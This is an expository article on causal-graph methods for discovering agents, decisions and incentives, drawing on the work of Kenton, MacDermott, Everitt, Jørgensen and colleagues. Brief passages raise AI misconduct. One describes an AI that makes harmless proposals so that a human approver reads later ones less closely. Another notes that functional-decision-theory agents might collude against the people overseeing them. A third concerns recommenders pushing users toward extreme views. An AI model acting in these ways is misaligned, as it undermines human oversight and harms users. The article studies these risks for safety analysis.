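The proof must also show that a variable W that nobody values never gets the utility label. A terminal edge from W̃ to some Ṽ would mean that V is a decision (assumption 4) and that its agent changed its rule because its expected utility changed. But the experimenter has fixed all the other mechanisms and cut W off from everything it affects, so changing W̃ can't alter anybody's utility. The terminal edges are therefore exactly the arrows in the drawing above, reversed, and by assumption 1 the connected groups are the agents.

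The proof of the remaining claim, that no ordinary variable gets labelled a decision, simply appeals to assumption 4, which is almost the same claim. If "decision" means whatever adapts in this way, the assumption is close to a definition and assumes little. But if it means something more, such as a considered choice by a person, the theorem does not rule out wrong labels.

Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions, under which Algorithm 2 finds a decision but may label other variables as decisions too. The model must include a utility that the decision affects, or a variable on the path from the decision to such a utility. That variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. There must also be mechanism interventions that would change the agent's best policy, and the agent must be able to respond to them.

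So trusting a negative result requires weaker assumptions than trusting a positive one. An auditor can use the weaker conditions to show that an automated filter is not making decisions, provided the changes they tried would have mattered to an agent in the filter's place. To show that the person's answer is a decision, the auditor must also rule out false positives, which requires assumption 4 or a separate argument.

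### Translating back

An analyst who already has a game graph can use Algorithm 3 to work out what the experiments should show. The algorithm draws the mechanised graph that the game graph implies. It gives every variable a mechanism, then uses a criterion called s-reachability (the s stands for "strategic") to determine which mechanisms matter to which decision rules. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced this criterion in 2003.

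The definition relies on d-connection, a standard rule for using a causal graph to tell whether learning one variable can tell us about another, given what we already know. Two variables are d-connected if an open path links them. A known variable blocks a path unless two arrows on the path point into it. Where two arrows do point into the same variable, the path is open only if we know that variable or something it affects. For instance, a fire and a faulty sensor can both set off an alarm. Once we know the alarm went off, learning that there was no fire makes a fault more likely.

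A variable V can be given an extra cause, V̂, that represents its mechanism. V is s-reachable from a decision D if V̂ is d-connected to the agent's utilities downstream of D, given D and everything the agent observes when choosing D. Roughly, this means that knowing V's mechanism could help the agent choose.

In the approval case, the person sees the AI's proposal A and gives an answer H. We assume the person values the outcome Y. To check whether the AI's way of picking proposals is relevant to the person's rule, we add a new cause Â of A. Both Â and the state of the computer, S, point to A, which the person knows, so the path Â → A ← S → Y is open. The AI's way of picking proposals is relevant because the person can't see the computer's state and has to infer it from the proposal. If we add an arrow S → H, so that the person also sees the state, S blocks the path and no other path is open.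 The person can then judge each proposal without knowing how the AI picked it.

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under their five assumptions, an arrow Ṽ → D̃ exists exactly when V is s-reachable from D. The arrow is terminal exactly when V is a utility of the agent who chooses D, and D affects V along a path that doesn't go through another of that agent's utilities. Hammond and colleagues define a more general kind of relevance that also covers agents who choose by principles other than best response.

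By Theorem 2, translating a game graph into a mechanised graph with Algorithm 3 and back with Algorithm 2 returns the original graph, so no information is lost. The round trip can fail when it starts from a mechanised graph, because a mechanised graph can contain arrows into the mechanisms of ordinary variables, and a game graph cannot record those arrows. By Theorem 3, it works if the mechanised graph comes from a game that satisfies the five assumptions and every mechanism with an incoming arrow also has an incoming terminal edge.

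This condition can determine whether a design is safe. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues considered a content recommender that is rewarded for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts, instead of actual clicks. Their game graph has no path from the user's later opinion, H₂, to the recommender's utility, U, so they concluded that the system has no incentive to change people's opinions. But engineers commonly fit such click predictors to data on past users. If users began to react differently to recommended content, the fitted predictor would change, and so would the recommender's policy.

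The mechanised graph shows this as a chain, H̃₂ → Ũ → D̃, while the game graph is the same with or without the chain. U is not a decision, because its mechanism keeps responding even though U has no effects. Algorithm 3 draws arrows only into decision rules. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust incentive analysis based on a game graph only when no non-decision mechanism has an incoming arrow.

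### The actor and the critic as two agents

The actor-critic system, which led Christiano to distrust incentive analysis, is a good test of the whole procedure. Let Q be the critic's list of estimates, A the actor's action, S the state and R the reward. The actor's utility is Y = Q(A), the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)². The object-level arrows are Q → Y, A → Y, A → S → R → W and Y → W. Q → A is absent because the actor learns from the critic's estimates between runs.

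Suppose that there are two actions, a and b, that estimates can be 0 or 1, and that initially a leads to a reward of 1 and b to a reward of 0. Leave-one-out experiments would find the following, among other things:

| What the experimenter holds fixed | What the experimenter changes | What happens | Arrow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The actor always picks a | The state mechanism, so that a leads to a reward of 0 | The critic's estimate for a falls from 1 to 0 | S̃ → Q̃ |
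| The critic always estimates 1 for a and 0 for b | The state mechanism, in the same way | The actor keeps picking a | none from S̃ to Ã |
| All mechanisms except those of the actor and critic | The critic's rule, so that it estimates 0 for a and 1 for b | The actor switches to b | Q̃ → Ã |
| The critic always estimates 1 for a and 0 for b | The actor's utility, so that low estimates are good | The actor switches to b | Ỹ → Ã |
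| The actor always picks a | The critic's utility, so that errors are good | The critic's estimate for a falls from 1 to 0 | W̃ → Q̃ |

Only the last two arrows in the table are terminal. The actor would respond to how Y comes about even if Y had no effect on the critic's score, and the critic would respond to how W comes about even if W had no effect on anything else. The arrow from the state mechanism to the critic's rule fails the value condition because the critic stops responding to how the state comes about if the reward stops depending on the state. The terminal edges Ỹ → Ã and W̃ → Q̃ don't connect to each other, so Algorithm 2 finds two agents, one with decision A and utility Y, the other with decision Q and utility W.

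In this example, drawing the actor as a chance node also hides the system's incentive to influence the reward. If the modeller assumes that the actor picks a half the time and b half the time, the average reward is 0.5 whatever the critic estimates, and the critic appears to have no influence on the state or the reward. In the real system, swapping the critic's estimates makes the actor switch from a to b, and the average reward drops from 1 to 0.

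The experiments would reveal this mistake, because a chance node has no incoming terminal edge and the actor's rule has one. But they wouldn't give us the right conclusion about incentives, because the single-agent test no longer applies. Kenton and colleagues say that a version for several agents would have to capture the joint influence of the actor and the critic. A person who always follows an AI adviser's top recommendation could take the actor's place. If we drew that person as part of the environment, an adviser scored only on its accuracy would seem to have no influence on what happens.

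### Has anyone run the algorithms?

Nobody appears to have published an implementation of Algorithms 1 and 2 or used them to label a real system. In their examples, Kenton and colleagues start from systems whose structure they already know and work out what the experiments would show. They think automatic discovery is most promising where experiments take few resources, as in software simulations. The open-source Python library that accompanies Hammond and colleagues' work lets users build game graphs and compute equilibria, but users have to specify the decisions themselves.

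MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out two limits of the approach: someone has to label the variables by hand as mechanism or object-level, and the answer is only yes or no. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt co-wrote both papers, so this is partly self-criticism. Everitt had already written in the Alignment Forum discussion that the work's main value was to clarify concepts, and that whether practical algorithms existed was "almost irrelevant".

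Leventov was more critical and denied that Kenton and colleagues had a valid method for discovering agents from data. He argued that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if the modeller can't intervene on it and sees it only through its object-level variable. This objection is weak for software, because a programmer can replace any function or freeze the critic's estimates. It is more serious for people, because leave-one-out discovery requires the experimenter to fix everyone else's decision rule while testing one person's, and nobody can set a colleague's rule directly. The experimenter could perhaps replace the colleague with someone who follows written instructions, as long as the person being tested knows about the replacement.

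MacDermott and colleagues did release code, but for a different measure, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. Given a candidate decision and a candidate utility, it measures how well the hypothesis that the decision is optimising that utility predicts behaviour. They model an agent at every level of competence, from perfect to random, and assume that it is otherwise as unpredictable as possible. The score is the average log-probability that the best-fitting of these models assigns to the actual choices, minus the log-probability under random choice.

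In MacDermott and colleagues' version of the mouse example, the mouse can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model gives an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for coin tosses, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores the maximum of 0.69. They also tested the measure on a simulated agent that has to reach a goal along the edge of a cliff in gusty wind. Its score fell as they made its choices more random or the goal easier to reach. When the goal was easier, doing well gave less evidence that the agent was trying.

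This measure needs no mechanism variables and gives a degree instead of a yes or no, but it is based on behaviour in only one environment. On the icy floor, with the cheese usually on the right, the clockwork toy that always rolls right would get the same maximum score as the mouse. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a goal may predict behaviour well by coincidence in one setting and fail in another. They suggest that looking at how behaviour changes under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate spurious goals from true ones, but they leave this to future work.

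## When does the method give a wrong or misleading answer?

Kenton and colleagues proved that their method works for systems that satisfy five assumptions, but real systems can break any of them. The journal version's abstract, reprinted as *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, adds a qualification to the 2022 abstract, that the algorithm finds agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". Some failures occur even when every experiment goes perfectly, because the algorithms misclassify the results or the finished game graph leaves out something important. Others occur because people and programs don't respond to the experiments as the proof requires.

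### A person and a robot with one goal

An assistance game (formerly called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is a model of a robot that helps a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. The person knows their own preference (θ), the robot has to infer it from what the person does, and both receive the same utility (U). Suppose the person wants either tea or coffee and presses one of two unmarked buttons (H). The robot sees which button they pressed and brings a drink (R). U is 1 if the drink is what the person wanted and 0 otherwise.

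The experiments give the right mechanised graph. If the experimenter reverses U so that only the wrong drink counts, the person changes buttons when the robot's rule is held fixed, and the robot changes drinks when the person's rule is held fixed. Ũ therefore has a terminal edge to each rule. The error comes in Algorithm 2, which treats everything connected by terminal edges as belonging to one agent. In Kenton and colleagues' version, where the person and the robot each move twice, the algorithm assigns all four decisions to a single agent. The game violates assumption 1, which requires each connected group to belong to one agent.

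Treating the person and the robot as one agent may matter little for predicting behaviour, since two agents who share a goal and coordinate well act much like one. For human control, the mistake is serious, because a control requirement specifies who decides. The requirement "the robot acts only if the person permits it" becomes "the agent acts only if the agent permits it". The game graph could stay the same even if the robot learned the person's tastes and engineers let it press the button itself. The error is also most likely for the robots that people would most want to build, since it arises when the robot shares the person's goal. If the robot instead aimed for a high star rating, and the model included the rating, the robot's terminal edge would come from the rating and the algorithm would keep the two agents apart.

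Kenton and colleagues suggest that sufficient recall might repair the grouping, though they don't develop the idea. A game graph has sufficient recall if, for each agent, the arrows among that agent's decision rules form no loop. Someone who remembers what they knew and did earlier can work out their last decision first and then reason backwards. Two decision-makers with different information may each need to know the other's rule, so a loop inside a group would suggest that the group contains more than one agent.

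This works for the drinks example. The best button to press depends on how the robot reads the buttons, and the best way to read them depends on how the person uses them, so the two rules form a loop. It also works when each side moves twice, if both see all earlier moves and only the person knows θ. By the s-reachability criterion, only one way of dividing the four decisions between two agents then leaves no loop inside either group, and it is the correct one.

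But the loop exists only because the robot can't observe θ, the person's tastes. If it could, its best rule would no longer depend on how the person uses the buttons, and the loop would disappear. The person and the robot would then count as one agent again, because the criterion doesn't distinguish a robot from a person who has the same goal and information. A specification of control still has to separate them, because the person may want to overrule the robot if its information or goal later turns out to be wrong.

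The repair can also treat one person as two agents. For example, somebody might decide in the morning what they will want to drink, put a red or blue sticker on the kettle, and by evening remember only the sticker. This case has the same graph as the one with the person and the robot, including the loop. No rule based only on the graph can tell the two cases apart, so an auditor also needs to know which person or machine physically produces each variable.

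### Agents that act through other agents' rules

Suppose a supplier makes a part carefully or carelessly (A), and a customer who can't see the difference decides whether to order it (B). The customer gains by ordering careful work and by declining careless work. The supplier gains 1 from an order, whether or not it takes care. In a single run, the supplier's care has no effect on its own utility, Uᴬ. But over many runs, the customer learns how careful the supplier usually is and orders accordingly. So the supplier's rule (Ã) affects its utility by changing the customer's rule (B̃), along the path Ã → B̃ → B → Uᴬ.

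Kenton and colleagues give an abstract example with this structure, in which Algorithm 2 labels both A and Uᴬ as chance nodes, so the game graph omits one of the two agents. The example breaks assumption 1 because the supplier's utility isn't downstream of its decision. Assumptions 2 and 3 also stop the supplier from using the longer path. A best response takes the customer's rule as given, so careful and careless work are equally good for the supplier, and it follows its fixed order for breaking ties. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents would learn to use this path in practice.

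*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) provides most of an answer, although it addresses a different puzzle. In Newcomb's problem, you can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In the mechanised graph, your decision rule affects both your decision and how the predictor makes its prediction, which affects what is in the opaque box.

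The supplier faces the same problem if we let care cost it 0.1. The order corresponds to the million, and the saving from careless work corresponds to the thousand. A supplier with a careful rule gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 per run, and one with a careless rule gets 0. Whether it chooses to be careful depends on how it calculates the value of its options. Applying MacDermott and colleagues' formulas gives the following:

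| Decision theory | What the supplier calculates | If it can't see whether the customer has ordered | If it sees the order first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | Utility if something outside the system set this one act, given what it has observed | careless | careless |
| Evidential | Utility given the news that it performs this act, and what it has observed | careful | careless |
| Updateless causal | Utility if something outside the system set its whole rule, ignoring observations | careful | careful |
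| Updateless evidential | Utility given the news that it has this rule, ignoring observations | careful | careful |
| Functional | Utility if every copy of its decision procedure followed this rule, ignoring observations | careful | careful |

An intervention on the act cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so a causal decision theorist learns nothing about the customer from its own choice. An evidential decision theorist treats careful work as evidence that its rule is careful, and so that the customer will order. Once it has seen the order, this reasoning no longer applies, because its choice is no longer evidence about whether the customer will order. "Updateless" theories evaluate the rule that the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand, so they recommend careful work whether or not the agent has seen the order.

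When care costs the supplier something, there is a path from A to Uᴬ and Algorithm 2 correctly labels A a decision. But an analyst who then solves the game by best response will predict careless work from all these suppliers, when only some of them are careless. When care is free, the label is wrong too. Dropping assumptions 2 and 3 would not be enough to correct it, because leave-one-out discovery fixes the customer's rule while testing the supplier's, and a supplier that knows this has nothing to gain from a good reputation, whatever its decision theory. The experimenter would have to let the customer adapt, and change the supplier's goal instead, for instance by filling its factory so that new orders became a burden. If the supplier then became careless, its earlier care was probably a way of winning orders. However, this experiment would no longer separate direct from indirect causes,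 which is why the other rules were fixed.

An AI system that needs a person's approval may have an incentive to make a long series of harmless proposals first. The person may start to read them less closely, which makes later approvals easier to get. An analysis that treats the person's rule for approving proposals as fixed would miss this incentive.

MacDermott and colleagues expect AI systems to meet such situations more often than people do, since others can copy or inspect a program's code. Copying also creates a problem for leave-one-out discovery, which has to change one program's rule while holding the other's fixed. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two programs with identical source code each choose to cooperate or defect. The experimenter can change one program's rule separately if that means altering one running copy, but not if it means altering the code both programs share.

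The choice between these meanings also determines what the programs should do. An updateless causal decision theorist thinks it controls its own copy and defects, while a functional decision theorist thinks it controls the shared procedure and cooperates. MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how to learn the effects of intervening on the shared procedure from experiments. Several safety proposals have AI agents police one another and depend on their not cooperating, but agents that reason like functional decision theorists might collude against the people overseeing them.

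### A recommender fitted to people it has influenced

In the earlier recommender example, Algorithm 2 labels every variable correctly, but a reader of the game graph can still draw the wrong conclusion. The worry is that content recommenders push users towards extreme views, because extreme users are more predictable and so easier to get clicks from. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues based the score (U) on a model (M) of the user's original opinions, so that later opinions (H₂) don't affect the score.

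The difficulty is that the predictions come from data on past users. Suppose that all users start out moderate and that engineers regularly refit the click predictor to these data. After a mild article, past users stayed moderate and clicked on 5 of the next 10 links. An extreme article won over a share s of users, who then clicked on 9 of the next 10 links, and put off the rest, who clicked on 3. The fitted predictor therefore predicts an average of 9s + 3(1 − s) = 3 + 6s clicks after an extreme article, which is more than the 5 after a mild article whenever s is above one third.

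If s is 0.5, the prediction is 6 clicks and the recommender shows the extreme article. If people become harder to sway and s falls to 0.2, refitting the predictor lowers the prediction to 4.2 clicks and the recommender switches to the mild article. The mechanised graph represents this effect as the chain H̃₂ → Ũ → D̃, which does not require an arrow from H₂ to U.

Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence on people, since the system adapts to how its recommendations affect them. That may be too strong, because the recommender's score doesn't depend on whether the article changes the current user's mind. But it shows the article because similar articles changed other people's minds, and the effect on users who read it is the same as if the system had aimed to change theirs.

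Everitt and colleagues probably meant predicted clicks to be computed in a way that doesn't depend on how past users changed, in which case their safety claim could hold. But the refitted predictor breaks Kenton and colleagues' condition for trusting such diagrams, which is that no mechanism of a chance or utility node has an incoming arrow. Kenton and colleagues think this assumption is often reasonable. It looks less reasonable for systems that engineers train on models of human reactions, such as a model of which answers people will approve. An analyst who wants to rely on the diagram should ask, for every variable that isn't a decision, whether somebody refits it to data and what those data depend on.

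In the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' summary, Leventov gave a different diagnosis. He argued that M is a mechanism variable, because it describes how the user's opinions work, and that the original diagram wrongly grouped it with the object-level variables. In his redrawn graph, the user model and the click predictor learn from the same data and so affect each other. He agreed that the arrows into Ũ should be removed if engineers fixed the click formula in advance. Kenton and colleagues don't appear to have replied, but the two accounts are compatible. If a diagram includes a learned model of a person as an ordinary variable, Leventov's account is a useful warning that the diagram may be missing a dependence on that person's behaviour.

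### People who don't know, don't care or respond slowly

The remaining failures concern how people behave in the experiments. The adaptation test changes the world, but people act on what they believe about it. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes this explicit by giving the agent a variable M for its own model of the world. (This is unrelated to the recommender's M.) In his definition, a causal decision theorist picks the act a with the highest expected utility according to that model:

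A = argmaxₐ E(U(a); M)

A change in the consequences of an act can change the choice only if it first changes M. Leventov similarly objected that the mouse on the ice learns the mechanisms from what happens to it. He would place the mechanisms in the mouse's brain, with arrows into them from the object-level variables. Kenton and colleagues handle this by waiting until the mouse has stopped learning, when its beliefs should be roughly right. An experimenter can check people's beliefs more directly by asking them what they think the consequences are.

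To see what happens when people don't meet the assumptions, suppose that 2% of an AI system's commands are harmful and that the person approving them can't tell which. Approving a harmless command gains 1, approving a harmful one loses L, and rejecting a command gains nothing. Approval is worth 0.98 − 0.02L on average, which is positive when L is below 49. With backups, L is 10 and approval is worth 0.78. The experimenter permanently switches off the backups, which raises L to 100 and makes approval worth −1.02.

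| The person | With backups | Without backups | Does the experimenter find the decision? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows, cares and chooses the best option | approves | rejects | yes |
| Never hears about the change | approves | approves | no |
| Bears none of the loss | approves | approves | no |
| Learns slowly, with an estimate of L that closes a tenth of the remaining gap each week | approves | rejects from week 6 | only if the test lasts that long |
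| Changes a habit only if keeping it costs more than 2 per command | approves | approves | no |
| Answers at random nine times in ten and otherwise chooses the best option | approves 55% | approves 45% | only with about 390 answers in each condition (5% false alarms, 80% power) |

All of these errors are missed decisions. We should expect this, because the experimenter draws an arrow only when a rule changes, and ignorance, indifference and inertia all keep rules the same. A weak intervention does too, as with the mouse. If L had risen only to 40, even the first person in the table would have gone on approving.

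False decisions arise when a rule changes for some other reason. For example, a supervisor might hear about the backups and order a clerk to reject everything. If the model leaves out the supervisor, the clerk's answer will look like the clerk's own decision. Chance can also produce a false decision. Suppose an automated filter passes commands at random, and the experimenter makes 40 independent comparisons to test the value condition and another 40 to test the purpose condition, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. The probability of at least one false alarm in 40 comparisons is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. The filter will look like a decision if there is at least one false alarm in the value tests and none in the purpose tests, which has a probability of about 0.87 × 0.13, or 11%.

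Chance is an even greater problem for real decisions. A person who adapts perfectly in the value tests still has an 87% chance of losing the label, because a single false alarm in the purpose tests removes it. A stricter threshold reduces both errors but requires more data. Kenton and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the experimenter knows the exact probabilities.

The purpose tests create another difficulty with people. The experimenter tells the person that their answers no longer have any effect, then checks that they stop responding to changes in the consequences. Assumption 3 requires the person to settle on one rule when their answers have no effect. They might instead keep rejecting dangerous commands, on principle or because they don't believe that the machine is ignoring them. The method would then not label their answers a decision, even though they may well be the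 most conscientious approver in the experiment.

These problems with people needn't worry someone who uses the method only as a thought experiment. In the discussion, Everitt wrote that an experiment somebody could run in principle helps to ground our thinking even if nobody runs it. An analyst can assume that the person knows about the change, cares about it and responds in the best way. The assistance game, the supplier and the recommender remain problems even under these assumptions, because they don't depend on anybody's ignorance or mistakes. For human control, assuming that the person is informed and motivated also leaves out much of what an auditor needs to find out. For example, a person who rejects commands when they know that the backups are off will pass the test in a study where the experimenter tells them. In a workplace where nobody tells them, they approve everything, but a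 game graph based on the study still shows their answer as a decision.

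## Does the answer change with the choice of variables?

Whether a variable counts as a decision depends on which other variables the modeller includes, even when every experiment goes perfectly and everyone in the system is rational. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this and illustrate it with a thermometer.

### One thermometer, three models

A designer draws a blueprint, a workshop builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are either correct or not. The causal graph is blueprint → thermometer → correctness. Suppose a Celsius thermometer needs marks 1.8 mm apart and a Fahrenheit one needs marks 1 mm apart. Suppose also that the designer writes the spacing as a bare number, which the workshop reads as millimetres.

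| Change that the designer knows about | Number on the blueprint | Marks on the thermometer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (readings in Celsius) | 1.8 | 1.8 mm apart |
| Readings must be in Fahrenheit | 1 | 1 mm apart |
| The workshop now reads numbers as centimetres | 0.18 | 1.8 mm apart |

A modeller who includes all three variables finds that the designer's rule responds to both changes. The response to the temperature scale is a terminal edge, so the blueprint is a decision and correctness is a utility. The designer would stop caring about the workshop's units if the thermometer had no effect on correctness, so the response to them is not terminal and the thermometer is a chance node.

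A second modeller leaves out the blueprint. In this model, changing the scale changes the thermometers, so the thermometer is a decision. This doesn't contradict the first model, because the thermometer's mechanism differs between the two. In the full model, the mechanism is how the workshop turns a blueprint into a thermometer, which is the same for both scales. Without the blueprint, the mechanism is which thermometers get made, and that includes the designer's adaptation to the scale.

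A third modeller leaves out correctness. The blueprint still responds to the workshop's units. The thermometer has no effects in this model, so there are none to cut off and the edge counts as terminal, which now makes the thermometer a utility.

| Variables in the model | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | decision | chance | utility |
| No blueprint | – | decision | utility |
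| No correctness | decision | utility | – |

Kenton and colleagues find all three descriptions reasonable, since we might well speak of a decision to produce a certain kind of thermometer. In general, they say, leaving a decision out of a model turns the variables it directly affects into decisions, and leaving out a utility turns its direct causes into utilities.

The rule for decisions needs a small qualification, because leaving a decision out of a model doesn't always turn all of its effects into decisions. Suppose a click starts a program and also makes a sound. In a model without the click, the start of the program becomes a decision if somebody cares what the program does. The sound doesn't become one, because it has no effects in the model and so can't meet the purpose condition. Leaving out one decision can also create several. If the click starts programs on two machines and the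 person cares about both, the model without the click has two decisions.

In the approval case, the recorded command counts as a decision in a model that includes it but leaves out the person's answer, regardless of who or what produced the command.

Adding an earlier variable can move the "decision" label from the later variable to the earlier one, but only if the later variable follows the earlier one by a fixed rule. If the workshop's staff also cared about accuracy and corrected bad blueprints, the thermometer would respond to the scale even with the designer's rule held fixed, and both variables would be decisions.

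With people, it is hard to know where to stop adding earlier variables. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, trace an action back from the muscles to the motor neurons and then to the motor cortex, and find no clear criterion for identifying which neural activity started it. In a sufficiently detailed model of the person, the label would presumably move from the click to something in the brain.

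### Ruling out bad choices

Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that represent something we care about, either for its own sake or as a means by which an agent can influence the world. It should be clear how to measure and intervene on both a variable and its mechanism. A variable's values should cover every possibility without overlapping. Variables should also be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another.

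The last requirement excludes some natural descriptions, such as one with a separate variable for each square that records whether the mouse on the ice is in it. "The mouse is in the left square" rules out "the mouse is in the right square" by logic, not by causation, so an experimenter can't set both to true. The mouse's position has to be a single variable.

All three thermometer models meet these requirements, so the advice doesn't help us choose between them. Kenton and colleagues add that the level of detail may affect whether the method finds an agent at all, and they mostly leave how to simplify game graphs to future work.

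### Causal abstraction

A causal abstraction is a simpler causal model that predicts the same effects of interventions as a more detailed one, under a stated translation between their variables. Suppose two people review every command, and a simpler model keeps only the number of approvals. If one approval is enough to run a command, the simpler model works, because setting the number to 1 has the same effect whoever approved. But if only the first reviewer's approval counts and the second reviewer only advises, setting the number to 1 could result in the command running or not, depending on who approved, so the simpler model isn't a valid abstraction.

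Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, extend this idea to mechanised models, in which rules can respond to one another. Their translation has two parts. A value mapping τ turns the values of the detailed variables into values of the simpler ones, and an intervention mapping ω does the same for interventions on mechanisms. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention m that ω can translate,

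P(τ(V) | do(m)) = P\*(V\* | do(ω(m)))

Here V and P belong to the detailed model, and V\* and P\* to the simpler one. In words, intervening on the detailed model and then simplifying the result gives the same distribution as simplifying the intervention and then applying it to the simpler model. If there are several equilibria, the two sets of distributions must match. The abstraction is strong if, in addition, every possible setting of the simpler model's mechanisms corresponds to some intervention on the detailed model.

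The model without the blueprint is a valid abstraction of the full thermometer model for changes to the temperature scale, since both predict that switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit moves the marks from 1.8 mm to 1 mm apart. The model without correctness has no variable for the scale and treats a 1.8 mm spacing as the designer's goal. It would wrongly predict the same blueprint after the switch, so it works only while the scale stays the same.

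### Trivial and non-trivial agents

Jørgensen and colleagues want to know when a group of agents behaves like a single agent, partly because several simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has. They first need a definition of an agent that works at any level of detail.

Their definition uses a rationality relation, which specifies the rules that an agent with a given utility could adopt for each possible setting of the other mechanisms, such as its best responses. A variable's mechanism is an agent, relative to a rationality relation and a utility, if the rule it follows is one of those allowed for every setting. Utilities are functions of the variables rather than nodes in the graph, because utility nodes could be linked by logic instead of causation, and a causal graph shouldn't contain such links. For example, two utility nodes would be logically linked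 if one person wanted more bicycles and another wanted fewer.

Anything can qualify as a best-response agent under this definition. If the utility is 5 whatever happens, every rule maximises expected utility, so a rock and the weather both qualify. Jørgensen and colleagues note that describing a rock this way yields no false predictions, but no substantive ones either.

They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose behaviour, given its direct causes, differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The mouse, unlike the clockwork toy, qualifies because it goes left after the cheese moves.

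This is a weaker requirement than the adaptation test. The forecasting model that a company refits every month fails that test, but it is a non-trivial agent with a constant utility. Excluding it would require ruling out constant utilities or adding something like the purpose condition.

### When agency cannot appear at a higher level

Jørgensen and colleagues use the definition to prove a useful negative result, their Proposition 16. Under a strong abstraction, a variable S\* in the simpler model is not a non-trivial agent if the translation loses no information about the direct causes of S\* and the detailed mechanisms behind S\* never respond to any other mechanism.

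The proof goes as follows:

1. Pick any two settings of the other mechanisms in the simpler model. Because the abstraction is strong, some detailed intervention produces each of them.
2. The detailed mechanisms behind S\* are the same under both interventions, so the detailed variables depend on their causes in the same way.
3. The translation keeps all the information about those causes, so this is still true after simplification.
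4. By the definition of an abstraction, the simpler model must agree. S\* therefore behaves the same way under both settings.

The translation has to preserve information, as the example of a fixed filter shows. Suppose the filter always passes commands that touch files and always blocks those that use the network, but the simpler model records only that the AI proposed a command. If the share of file commands among the AI's proposals falls from 80% to 20%, so does the share of commands that pass. In the simpler model, the filter's rule seems to have responded to the AI's behaviour, so the filter counts as a non-trivial agent.

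The proposition seems to need a further condition, given the thermometer example. If the detailed model is the full model, leaving out the blueprint gives a simpler model that is a strong abstraction, since it correctly predicts what happens when somebody changes the scale or dictates the thermometer. The thermometer has no direct causes in the simpler model, so the translation can't lose information about them. The workshop's way of reading blueprints never responds to anything. Both conditions therefore hold, but the thermometer is still a non-trivial agent in the simpler model because it changes with the scale.

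The problem is that step 2 of the proof doesn't account for an adaptive cause that the simpler model omits. The result seems to hold if the simpler model keeps every direct cause of the variable. An auditor could then use it to show that a chain of fixed filters doesn't become a decision-maker when someone draws it as a single node. Jørgensen and colleagues present the proposition as a first example and call for a fuller theory of when agency emerges.

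### The actor-critic as one agent

Kenton and colleagues found two agents in the actor-critic system but also drew a coarser diagram with one agent that seeks reward. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that Kenton's group gave no argument for the coarser diagram, and they supply one.

Their version has two actions, two states and a reward of 0 or 1. The critic's best response is to estimate the true expected reward of each action, and the actor's is to pick the action with the higher estimate. Substituting the critic's rule into the actor's gives a rule that picks the action with the higher true expected reward, as a single reward-seeking agent would. Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and action 1 leads there with probability 0.9, and the probability of reward is 0.1 in state 0 and 0.8 in state 1. The expected rewards are 0.24 and 0.73, so the system picks action 1. If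 somebody swaps the two reward probabilities, the expected rewards become 0.66 and 0.17, and the system switches to action 0. The two-agent and one-agent models both predict these choices.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree for all interventions on the action, the state and the reward, so the one-agent model is a strong abstraction (their Proposition 17). This supports the coarser diagram and what it implies about the system's incentives, but only for those interventions. If an engineer freezes the critic's estimates, the actor stops responding to rewards, and the one-agent model has no variable to represent this.

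### Two agents with the same goal

Jørgensen and colleagues show that treating agents with the same goal as a single agent can be wrong, even as a prediction of behaviour. Algorithm 2 does this with a person and a robot that share a utility. For example, suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 2 if both choose 1, receives 1 if both choose 0, and receives nothing if their choices differ.

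A single agent that made both choices would always choose 1 and 1. But if the two agents only play best responses to each other, they can also stay at 0 and 0, because neither gains by switching alone. The one-agent model doesn't allow this outcome, so it is not a valid abstraction.

The result changes if each agent reasons as a "first mover", assuming the other will adapt to its choice. Both then choose 1, and the one-agent model is a strong abstraction. So whether a person and an assistant with the same goal act as one agent also depends on how they reason about each other.

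### Can a country be an agent?

Exact abstractions are probably rare outside small examples. Jørgensen and colleagues also simulate a larger case in which they can only measure how closely a simpler model fits. Five countries with 1,000 citizens between them (99 in the smallest, 412 in the largest) each vote on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. The simpler model replaces each country's citizens with one agent that has a utility of the same form, with country-level numbers A, B and D. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives the country's best response:

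q = A/(2B) − (D/B)·Q

The interventions reduce the value of a for individual citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. To translate the interventions into changes in the countries' preferences, Jørgensen and colleagues assume that the interventions affect A/B but not D/B. They estimate a country's D/B by intervening only on other countries and observing how its pollution changes with the world total. They then train a neural network on 1,000 interventions to predict A/B from what happened to each citizen, and test the results on 500 new interventions. They compare these results with a baseline in which the interventions are assumed to change nothing.

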